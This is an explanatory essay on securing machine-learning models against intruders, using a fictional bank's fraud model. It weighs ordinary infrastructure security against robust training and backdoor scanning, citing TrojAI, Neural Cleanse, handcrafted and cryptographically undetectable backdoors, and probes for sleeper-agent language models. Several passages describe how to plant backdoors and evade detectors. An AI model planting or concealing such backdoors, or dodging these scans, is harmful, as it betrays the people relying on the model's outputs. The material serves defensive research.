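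Altering the weights takes more work, but the attacker's program doesn't have to stay on the machine afterward. A program that falsifies scores must run every time a payment arrives, and the attack ends when somebody removes it, whereas a backdoored model keeps responding to its trigger after the attacker has gone. If the attacker plants the backdoor on the training server, the bank's own registry will also deliver it to every scoring server, including those the attacker never entered.

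Another reason, according to Costales and colleagues, is that altered weights are hard to interpret. Investigators who find a malicious program can eventually work out what it was for, however well its author disguised it. If they find a thousand changed numbers instead, they may learn very little about which inputs trigger the backdoor. This makes the damage harder to assess but has less effect on repair, since a bank with a clean copy of the model can restore it without understanding the changes. Costales and colleagues add that overwriting numbers is less likely to crash the system than injecting code, and a crash can reveal an intruder.

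Falsified scores and altered weights also call for different checks. To catch falsified scores, the bank can run the same model on the same payment on a clean machine and compare the results. That test won't catch altered weights if both machines use the altered file, because both will produce the same wrong score. Comparing the weights in memory with the registry's copy will reveal a patch made on a scoring server. But if the attacker interfered with the data, the training code or the runtime, the registry's copy already contains the backdoor, and there has never been a clean version of that model to compare it with.

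## The case for ordinary security first

An intruder who controls a bank's scoring server can approve a fraudulent payment by changing its score, and has little reason to design an adversarial example. Based on comparisons like this, researchers who would put ordinary security first expect attackers to take the easiest route that works. For most companies, they argue, that means stolen passwords, unpatched software or badly configured servers, so money and staff should go to fixing these problems before defending the model.

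Raff and colleagues use "security" for the infrastructure around a model's maintenance, validation and deployment, and "robustness" for the mechanisms that specifically counter attacks on machine learning. Training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and a bank that retrains every week would need that extra computation every week. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. By Raff and colleagues' count, only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

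### Attacks that need a break-in

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants and how much the attacker knows. Evasion means fooling a model with adversarial examples. Inversion extracts the training data, and model stealing extracts a copy of the model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the model's outputs, while a grey-box attacker knows some of the details. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defences and has a copy of the training data.

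| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Realistic" means the attack has a reasonable chance of success, and Raff and colleagues count a robust model as an important defence only against these attacks. "Solvable" means other techniques already deal with the attack well. One is differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person's data. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company has been negligent, and an "impractical" one requires so much information that collecting it would cost the attacker too much. The ratings apply to an average company and are based on the researchers' judgement, not on counts of attacks.

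In the white-box column, Raff and colleagues argue that outsiders rarely know everything about a company's model, and that an attacker who does has usually broken in first. A robust model then helps only after other defences have failed, so they call it a secondary line of defence. They add that an attacker with so much access probably has easier ways to do harm.

They give the example of a hospital, where an attacker could alter a medical image so that a model changes its diagnosis from benign to cancer, or the reverse, as other researchers had shown. The attacker would have to reach the image and change it without anyone noticing. Changing the diagnosis in the patient's record would take far less effort and have the same result. Similarly, malware writers don't need machine learning to hide a program from antivirus products, because they can disguise its contents with widely available "packing"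 tools.

The comparison also applies well to the bank, where changing a score is equivalent to changing the hospital record. But the comparison covers only a single result. If an intruder wants thousands of wrong diagnoses, installing a lasting backdoor may take less work than changing every record. The hospital example therefore shows that an intruder seldom needs an adversarial example, though an intruder may still want to alter the model.

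The table also omits this second kind of attacker. Its columns describe what the attacker knows, and none of its rows cover the write access needed to overwrite the weights of a running model. The word "impractical" describes how hard the information is to get from outside, but an intruder on the bank's training server finds the data, the code and the finished model in one place and can copy them easily. The white-box column therefore gives the bank a good reason to keep intruders out, but it is a poor guide to what an intruder could do once inside.

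### What attackers do in practice

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already compared the effort of different attacks. They reviewed the literature on defences against small changes to an input, including well over fifty papers in which the attacker follows much the same rules, receiving a random input and changing it only within a fixed budget, the $\epsilon$ of the definition. They looked for a real product or service where attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can write a new message instead of altering a given one.

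The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues involves stickers that researchers had designed to make image classifiers misread a stop sign, as a warning about self-driving cars. An attacker who wants a car to miss the sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Gilmer and colleagues use such cases to test whether a threat is realistic. If the attacker has an easier way to reach the goal without a wrong classification, research on adversarial examples may not address what matters for that system's security.

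They also argue that a robust model can be easier to attack. An attacker can submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy gives this attacker more mistakes to find. To see how far robustness extends beyond the budget, they tested the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best available under the usual rules. When they altered only the background around each digit, but without limit, the model had no robustness left. They could also fool it without any knowledge of the model by drawing randomly angled lines across the digits, and half the time they found an error within six tries.

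One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this. He thought the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. This is a serious objection for a bank, which can lose far more money to one reliable way of disguising fraudulent payments than to a thousand scattered mistakes, because fraudsters will keep using a method that works.

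Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from examples. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. The title refers to the usual way of making adversarial examples, by following the model's gradient. In August 2022 the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports when they searched for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

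A security company then gave them a month of records from its commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. In those 100, they found simple tricks:

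| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Some pages combined several tricks, and the remaining cases used a few less common ones. Phishers have used similar methods against text recognition for decades.

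Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that nobody used gradients, since they can't tell from a page how its maker arrived at it. In slides for a 2023 talk, they answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The study also looked at pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed a really successful adversarial example, which would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and often work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

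A competition they analysed also shows attackers succeeding with simple methods. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and spent 42 days on the task. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished in 12 days. The winners and the third-placed contestant all relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

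Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook stops spam. Its system checks whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine, whether the account behaves normally and, last, whether the content is acceptable. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check failed and has to guess what to change. This uncertainty protects the system well against outsiders, but it would do much less against an intruder with read access to the servers, who could look up which check failed.

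### What practitioners report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. Only five described an attack on machine learning, three of evasion and two of poisoning, and it was doubtful that two of the evasion cases were deliberate. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify.

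In one of the two poisoning cases, employees of a partner company who labeled training data feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. They did not need to break in, because their job required write access to the labels. Ordinary security includes deciding whom to trust with such access, but passwords and software updates would not have stopped them.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 what outsiders could access. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 75.5% said the same of the model. Only 4.1%, about 11 people, described a system on which an outsider could both inspect the model and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% described one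 that met the requirements for evasion without access to the model. These answers support Raff and colleagues' rating of evasion as realistic for an attacker who can only send inputs but rare for one who knows the model.

Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online groups, so the sample was not random, and most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The reported margin of error of about 6% assumes a random sample. More important for a compromised host, they asked about access that companies knowingly allow. An intruder doesn't need the company's permission, so a break-in can move a system from the 75.5% with a private model to the 4.1% open to white-box evasion. The survey therefore shows how much these companies depend on ordinary security to keep their models private, but not how often that security fails.

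Of the participants, 48.1% also said they further trained third-party models on their own data. Securing their own machines would not protect these companies from a backdoor planted in a model before they downloaded it.

Some researchers still hold this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient-based attacks on models that look for intruders in network traffic as impractical, partly because a real attacker can't see a deployed model's gradients. It also describes most defences against these attacks as resource-intensive for what they achieve. But an intruder with read access to the machine that runs the detector could copy the model and compute its gradients.

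### How much accuracy a robust model can give up

Raff and colleagues express the choice between an ordinary and a robust model as a comparison of costs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of all predictions that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model handles an attack like any other input and gets it wrong at its normal error rate, $1-A+z$. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

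$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

On each side, the first term is the cost of ordinary mistakes and the second is the cost of attacks. Subtracting $c_n(1-p)(1-A)$ from both sides and collecting the terms that contain $z$ gives

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

The paper's simplified equation has $c_n$ in one place where it should have $c_nz$. The 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues has the same mistake. It doesn't affect their main result, because when both kinds of error are weighted equally, the correct formula reduces to the one they use, $z=pA$.

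Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks. Then $z$ is 0.95 percentage points, and a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. If only one prediction in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model needs accuracy above 94.99%, so almost any loss of accuracy rules it out.

The minimum accuracy falls if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan. A borrower the bank approved by mistake may still repay, or a court may order repayment, but a criminal may already have moved the money abroad. When 1% of inputs are attacks and the ordinary model is 95% accurate, the formula gives a minimum accuracy of 86.3% if an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, and 47.3% if it costs a hundred times as much. A bank that loses large sums to each successful fraud could therefore justify a much less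 accurate model than the equal-cost example suggests.

The extra cost of training counts against the robust model. If every error costs the same amount, $c$, the robust model saves $c(pA-z)$ per prediction. With errors at $100 each, 1% attacks and a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy, the saving is 45 cents per prediction, and the extra training has to cost less than that. If $z$ is larger than $pA$, the robust model loses money even when training is free. For a given $p$ and $z$, the saving grows with $A$, because an attack does more damage to a model that would otherwise have been right. This contradicts Raff and colleagues' own remark that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate.

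Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, with measured accuracies for three image classifiers: one with no defence and two with different forms of adversarial training. The more robust of the two defended models was a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the attack in the test. The other defended model withstood attacks better than the undefended one, but was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

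Companies rarely know $p$. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions against careful labels, which would give an upper limit on the share that are attacks. On a compromised host, an intruder could alter the predictions before anyone checks them, so the bank would have to collect the sample and the labels somewhere else.

Their equation assumes that a robust model can resist every attack, which isn't true of attackers with write access. The following extension is not in their paper. Suppose that a share $w$ of attacks comes from people who can change the weights or the scores, and that robustness does nothing against them. With both kinds of error costing one unit, the ordinary model costs $(1-p)(1-A)+p$ as before. The robust model now costs

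$$(1-p)(1-A+z)+p(1-w)(1-A+z)+pw,$$

where the last term is the attacks that succeed regardless. Setting the two costs equal gives

$$z=\frac{p(1-w)A}{1-pw}.$$

If half the attacks come from people with write access, the robust model in the original example has to be about 94.52% accurate, up from 94.05%. If 90% of them do, the minimum is about 94.90%. If all attacks involve write access, the robust model can't give up any accuracy, however much a successful attack costs. Nobody has measured this share, $w$, and whether real intruders alter models at all is a separate question. Still, a robust model is worth less to an organisation that worries more about intruders who change things.

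This supports only part of the case for ordinary security. The equation has no term for what ordinary security costs or how many break-ins it prevents, so the equation can show that a robust model isn't worth its price, but not that the bank would do better to spend the money on access controls. It also applies only to robustness against adversarial examples. Other checks on the model, such as scanning for backdoors, would need their own calculations.

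### When the intruder steals a copy

The case for ordinary security is weakest against an intruder who can read the model but not change it. With a stolen copy, a fraudster can test millions of invented payments on a private computer and submit only those that work to the bank, which never sees the failed attempts. The bank's own model is unchanged, so a robust model would keep whatever resistance it had. Raff and colleagues largely accept this, writing that a robust model is most likely to be useful where someone has already compromised the company's systems.

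A change to the equation shows how much theft matters. This step isn't in their paper either. Instead of assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, let a share $s$ succeed. With equal costs, the robust model can then give up

$$z=p\,\big(s-(1-A)\big).$$

Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with partial knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the acceptable loss of accuracy from switching to a robust model is 0.28 percentage points when 33% of attacks succeed and 0.95 points when all of them do. A theft that gives attackers full knowledge therefore more than triples the acceptable loss. The true increase is probably smaller, because robust models don't resist every attack.

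*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested how much full knowledge of a model helps an attacker against a system in everyday use. Gmail scans attachments for malicious software. Because thorough scanning is slow, a model called Magika helps identify each file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right specialised scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same weights, so the researchers had what a thief with read access would have. They looked for bytes they could change without damaging the file, such as those in comments, and used the model's gradient to choose new values.

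Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika, the small model that sorts the files for scanning, on about 90% of files across seven common formats by changing 13 bytes. With Gmail's permission, they then successfully sent a malicious PDF to their own account. For this complete attack, they chose a file that popular antivirus products didn't recognise and removed its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. They argue that fooling Magika was easier than disguising the malicious program from the scanner itself, which answers the claim that attackers always have an easier route than attacking the model. But this was an experiment, so it isn't evidence that criminals compute gradients.

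They also measured how much the attack depends on the exact weights. With ten changed bytes, adversarial examples made using a single model worked 90% of the time against that model and 35% of the time against a copy of Magika that differed only in the random choices made during training. Attackers who trained several models of their own and fooled all of them at once succeeded much more often. Raff and colleagues also recommend retraining often so that attacks go out of date. The bank retrains every week, but each new model shares about 51 of its 52 weeks of data with the one before, so an adversarial example that works on a stolen model may well work on its successor. An intruder who keeps read access can also copy the new model.

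Nasr and colleagues later developed a defence, which Gmail now uses. Against the defended model, even an attacker with large resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. They designed the defence for attackers who know the training method but not the production weights or certain other secrets. A thief with read access to Gmail's servers could obtain the weights and those secrets too. A defence against someone who has stolen the model has to work even when the thief knows everything about it. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are meant to do this, but they reduce accuracy, which is why Raff and colleagues advised most companies against them.

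Their own case studies contain the same exception. They examined eight reported attacks and found robust methods most useful in two situations. In one, a break-in or leak has exposed the model or its data. A facial recognition service, for example, left its training data and code open to anyone through a badly configured server. In the other, the company gives the model to its customers. Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, found text that it treated as a sign of harmless software, and added that text to malicious files, which the product then accepted. Keeping intruders off Cylance's servers would not have prevented this attack.

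Raff and colleagues also say robustness should be a primary concern for governments, companies that supply models to others, and banks, where a successful attack pays well enough to attract constant attempts. The fictional bank is one of their exceptions. They recommend that everyone else plan for robustness in the long term, because if a company improves only its ordinary security, the model will eventually become the easiest thing to attack.

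## The case for checking the model itself

Researchers who favour checking the model argue that securing the machines again doesn't show whether the model trained on them is safe to use. A bank that finds an intruder on its training server can rebuild the machine and change every password, yet still score payments with a model that the intruder altered, because the registry will keep delivering the backdoored file, even to clean scoring servers.

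Weekly retraining replaces altered weights but leaves the false labels in the bank's training data. Companies also often build a new model by adapting an old one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that backdoors planted with BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, could survive such adaptation.

The model may also be the only evidence left. If nobody noticed the intrusion at the time, the relevant logs may be gone before anyone looks for them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag changed code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. Finding it takes methods designed for the purpose. *AI Integrity* lists audits of the data and of the model as two of four layers of defence, alongside secure infrastructure and monitoring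 of the model in use, and describes all four as underdeveloped.

### A separate machine for the check

These checks should run on a machine the intruder never controlled, because anyone with administrator rights on a compromised host can alter the checking program or its report. The bank would copy the suspect model to that machine and keep a clean reference set there, meaning a small body of data it assumes nobody has tampered with. Some older models it trusts would also be useful.

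TrojAI, the research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, ran its tests in a similar way. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the programme in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoored models. Research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained packages, and NIST ran each one on hidden models inside a virtual machine with its network connection switched off. NIST isolated the tests to protect its own computers from the teams' code and to keep the test models secret. A bank would need the same isolation because loading a suspect pickle file could compromise the machine inspecting it.

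The check covers only the file that reaches it, so it can't catch falsified scores.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a suspect model and works backwards to the trigger. In the notation of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adding a trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern and the mask $m$ is 1 for the pixels that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest mask that makes the model assign at least 99% of clean images to that class. It does this by following the model's gradient, adjusting the pattern and shrinking the mask as it goes.

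For most classes the mask has to be large, because making the model label pictures of everything else "bird", for example, means changing much of each picture. A backdoor lets a small change have the same effect. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and investigators can examine the recovered pattern. The bank's classifier has only two classes, too few to show that one is unusual, so the bank would have to compare its masks with those from older models it trusts.

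The search can be slow. In one TrojAI round, detectors had ten minutes to examine a model that finds objects in photographs, but several existing scanners took 50 hours on average. A Purdue University team cut this to a few hundred seconds by testing only the most likely pairs of classes and dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

Text needs a different approach because a word can't change by a small amount. The same team represented an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every word in the model's vocabulary. Their method uses gradients to adjust the weights and gradually forces the mixture towards a single word.

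Small patterns in the input can also change a clean model's answers. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and report that they caused false alarms throughout the programme. Such an alarm isn't evidence of tampering, but it may still identify a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

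### Weights and activations

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model. One TrojAI team used only the last layer of an image classifier, where each class has its own row of weights. A backdoored model must assign almost any image containing the trigger to the target class, so that class's row has unusually large positive weights. The team summed each row and applied a standard statistical test for a single outlier. This works for backdoors that affect every class, in networks where the values entering the last layer are never negative.

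Most teams used a more general method. They computed summary statistics for every layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and trained a second classifier to separate known clean models from known backdoored ones. This detector is fast once trained, but the defender first needs clean and backdoored models similar to the suspect one. The bank could make its own by training small batches of models on trusted data and planting backdoors in half of them. Its old weekly models would provide clean examples with less work, if the bank trained them before the intruder arrived.

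Activations are the values a model computes internally for a particular input. To build a simple probe, a defender averages the activations for inputs that set off the backdoor, does the same for inputs that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, and an input whose activations lie far along it is suspicious. TrojAI researchers tried this on 40 language models and found that the best probe for a typical backdoor separated the two kinds of input almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, which a defender normally doesn't.

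Building a probe may not always require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when given a hidden trigger. Probes built from generic pairs of contrasting texts, none containing the trigger, still detected when the models were about to misbehave. Such a probe has to run while the model is in use, since it reacts only when the trigger arrives.

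### Filtering the training data

Poison filters try to remove bad examples before the final model learns from them. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes them as searching for properties typical of backdoors, such as distinctive patterns or inconsistent labels. In a common method, the defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, records its activations for every example, and examines them one label at a time. If an attacker has added a trigger to pictures of dogs and labelled them "cat", the model classifies them by the trigger rather than by catlike features, so their activations tend to form a separate group within the "cat" label. The defender deletes that group and trains again.

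This wouldn't catch the relabelled gift card purchases in the earlier example. The 30 false "honest" labels sit among 80 true ones on payments of the same kind, so they don't form a separate group. Only the original dispute records would show which labels were wrong.

Filtering is also hard when the dataset is very large. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About the same number was enough for larger models trained on more data, so a random sample of a fixed size is less likely to include a malicious document as the dataset grows.

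### What TrojAI found

During the programme, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They released some for training detectors and kept others hidden for testing. The table shows results from several rounds, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

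| Type of model | Models in the test set | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | 120 | 0.99 | Not listed |
| Object detectors | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation agents | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 240 | 0.95 | Not listed |
| Android malware detectors | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
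| Large language models | 12 | Not listed | 1.00 |

The result for the PDF malware detectors is encouraging because they are the closest to the bank's model, as small networks that classify lists of numerical features. But the network traffic classifiers also did a job much like fraud detection, and both approaches struggled with them. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has others to compare them with, and that trigger inversion arguably worked better as models grew. They also found that a method built for one kind of model often failed on another. Many detection methods were very sensitive to how the developers had trained the suspect model, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

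A high AUC can still leave the bank with many false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which would be a good result by TrojAI's standards. A bank that scans a new model every week would get about five false alarms a year. If one model in a hundred were backdoored, only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. After a known break-in on the training server, the bank might put the chance of a backdoor at one in two, and nine alarms in ten would then be genuine. The scanner is therefore much more informative when the bank already suspects something than when it is looking for an intrusion nobody noticed.

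Finding a backdoor doesn't remove it, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that the repair eliminated by the share of normal performance that the model kept. The best method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94, but the top entry on a leaderboard for language models scored only 0.52.

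### Language models

The summary of the TrojAI report calls language models a security crisis and says that they make traditional detection methods obsolete, yet four teams achieved a perfect AUC in the 2024 round. That round tested only 12 models, and each backdoor used a fixed phrase to produce a fixed reply. The summary's warning is about subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

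BAIT, the Purdue team's detector, relies on the backdoor producing a fixed reply. A language model with such a backdoor has learned the reply so well that each word strongly predicts the next. If the defender adds the reply's first word to ordinary prompts, the rest tends to follow, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every item in the model's vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if an unusually certain continuation appears. If a backdoor instead made the model write insecure code, differently each time, there would be no fixed reply for BAIT to find.

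The perfect scores also depended on how reliable the backdoors were. Every backdoor in the 2024 round had to work at least 95% of the time. When researchers ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can submit many fraudulent payments doesn't need all of them to succeed, so a less reliable backdoor may be enough.

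Later scanners have done well on similar tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them. For backdoors that produced insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

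*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) presents a backdoor triggered by emotional style and observes that most detectors still depend on finding a local anomaly, a large change in output or a recoverable trigger. *BackFlush* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that many methods take a lot of computation because they need repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search.

### Backdoors built by hand

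Most detectors grew out of research on poisoning, but an intruder with write access to the model registry can set the weights directly. Hong and colleagues added backdoors to trained image classifiers by editing their weights. They found neurons that contributed little to normal accuracy, strengthened their response to a trigger and connected them to the attacker's chosen class. They needed no training data, only 50 to 250 similar images, and the work took between a few minutes and an hour per model. The backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

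They then adapted the backdoors to particular defences. Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers, so they used a larger one. On handwritten digits, a pattern larger than 12 by 12 pixels cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate to 10%, while the backdoor still worked over 98% of the time. With an 8-by-8 pattern, they escaped detection completely by letting the backdoor's success rate fall to 93%.

Attempts to remove the backdoors without finding them also had limited success. Further training on clean data, known as fine-tuning, reduced the backdoors' success rate by at most about 11%, because the edited neurons stayed inactive on clean images and training did not change their weights. Fine-pruning, which first deletes the parts of a network that are rarely active on clean images, left success rates of at least 81%. On CIFAR-10, however, fine-pruning weakened the handmade backdoors more than the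 poisoned ones.

Hong and colleagues do not expect a complete defence. They compare a neural network to a compiled program, in which no automatic tool can find every hidden function, and argue that an attacker who knows a defence can always work around it. They also believe that for any particular backdoored network, some defence exists that would detect it. Their experiments on small image classifiers support the claim about known defences, but the claim about all possible defences rests on the analogy.

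### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes a way to put a backdoor into any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The paper proves that to find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This guarantee applies to testers who can only submit inputs, and someone who can read the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

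Another attack can escape detection even when a defender inspects all the weights and training data. It applies to algorithms that draw random features and then learn only how much weight to give each one. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting features from untampered ones, but the attacker knows a hidden pattern in them and can use it to change the model's answers. An intruder on the bank's training server would have the control this attack needs.

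Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This means no method can detect every backdoor, but it doesn't establish how many of the backdoors planted in real attacks a scanner would find. The proof that backdoors can stay hidden even when the whole model is inspected covers learning with random features, not deep networks in general. It also doesn't rule out preventing a backdoor or replacing the model. The bank could supply the random numbers from a trusted machine and confirm that the training job used them, or train a new model elsewhere without establishing whether the old one had a backdoor.

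An attacker who can change only the labels has much less room to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule $V$ that decides which inputs set off a backdoor. The attacker labels a sample $S$ according to the rule and trains a model on it. If the backdoor works, the training procedure must have learned $V$ from $S$. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can therefore run the same procedure and obtain

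$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x),$$

where $B$ reports whether the backdoor fires on input $x$. This copy of the rule is about as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a bank that has noticed nothing won't have. Kaneko also addresses only whether a defender can reconstruct the rule, not whether they can tell that a backdoor exists. The most important limitation for a compromised host is that the proof excludes attackers who control the weights or the randomness of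 training.

### Defences that assume honest training

Many defences against poisoning make a similar exclusion. Mithridates measures how much of the training data an attacker would have to poison before the model learned a simple backdoor, and searches for training settings that raise this share. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that it made models three to five times as resistant with only a small loss of accuracy. They state that training must take place in a trusted environment and put attacks on the training infrastructure out of scope. This scope excludes their own earlier attack, which altered the loss calculation.

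The assumption is reasonable for a company that collects data from strangers, because each extra poisoned example takes an outsider more effort. But an administrator on the training server can poison five times as many examples almost as easily, or change the settings back. Poison filters have the same weakness, because the training program might not use the data the filter approved.

Scanners that examine a finished model have fewer requirements. TrojAI assumed that an untrustworthy supplier had trained the model, so its detectors need only an uncompromised machine to run the scan and suitable reference data or models. Scanners are also easier to add to an existing pipeline than training-time defences. Of those that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reviewed, one slows training by a factor of 3 to 12 and another requires 1,000 models instead of one.

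### What an imperfect check is worth

Defenders reply that a scanner doesn't have to catch every backdoor, as long as evading it forces the attacker to give something up. The handmade backdoors offer some support for this. A 12-by-12 trigger covers 18% of a handwritten digit image, so a person could easily see it. With a 4-by-4 trigger, Hong and colleagues had to cut the success rate by 46% to evade Neural Cleanse. Costales and colleagues lost some accuracy when they hid a backdoor from STRIP.

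Attackers can also sometimes evade a scanner without weakening the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test that reads part of the trigger phrase from a language model's weights. It identified an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It recovered none of 16 when the attacker knew which part of the model the test scanned and trained around it. In eight of those 16 models, the attacker had filled the untouched part with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. *(A)iSpy* also defeated several detectors with little loss of attack success. How much a scanner hinders an attacker therefore depends on the scanner, and a published test with a fixed rule may hinder them very little.

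The bank can make evasion harder by using several scanners and keeping its choice of scanners, their thresholds and its reference models away from the pipeline. An intruder who can copy the scanner can privately test altered models against it until one passes. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team, although their advantage on further hidden models varied.

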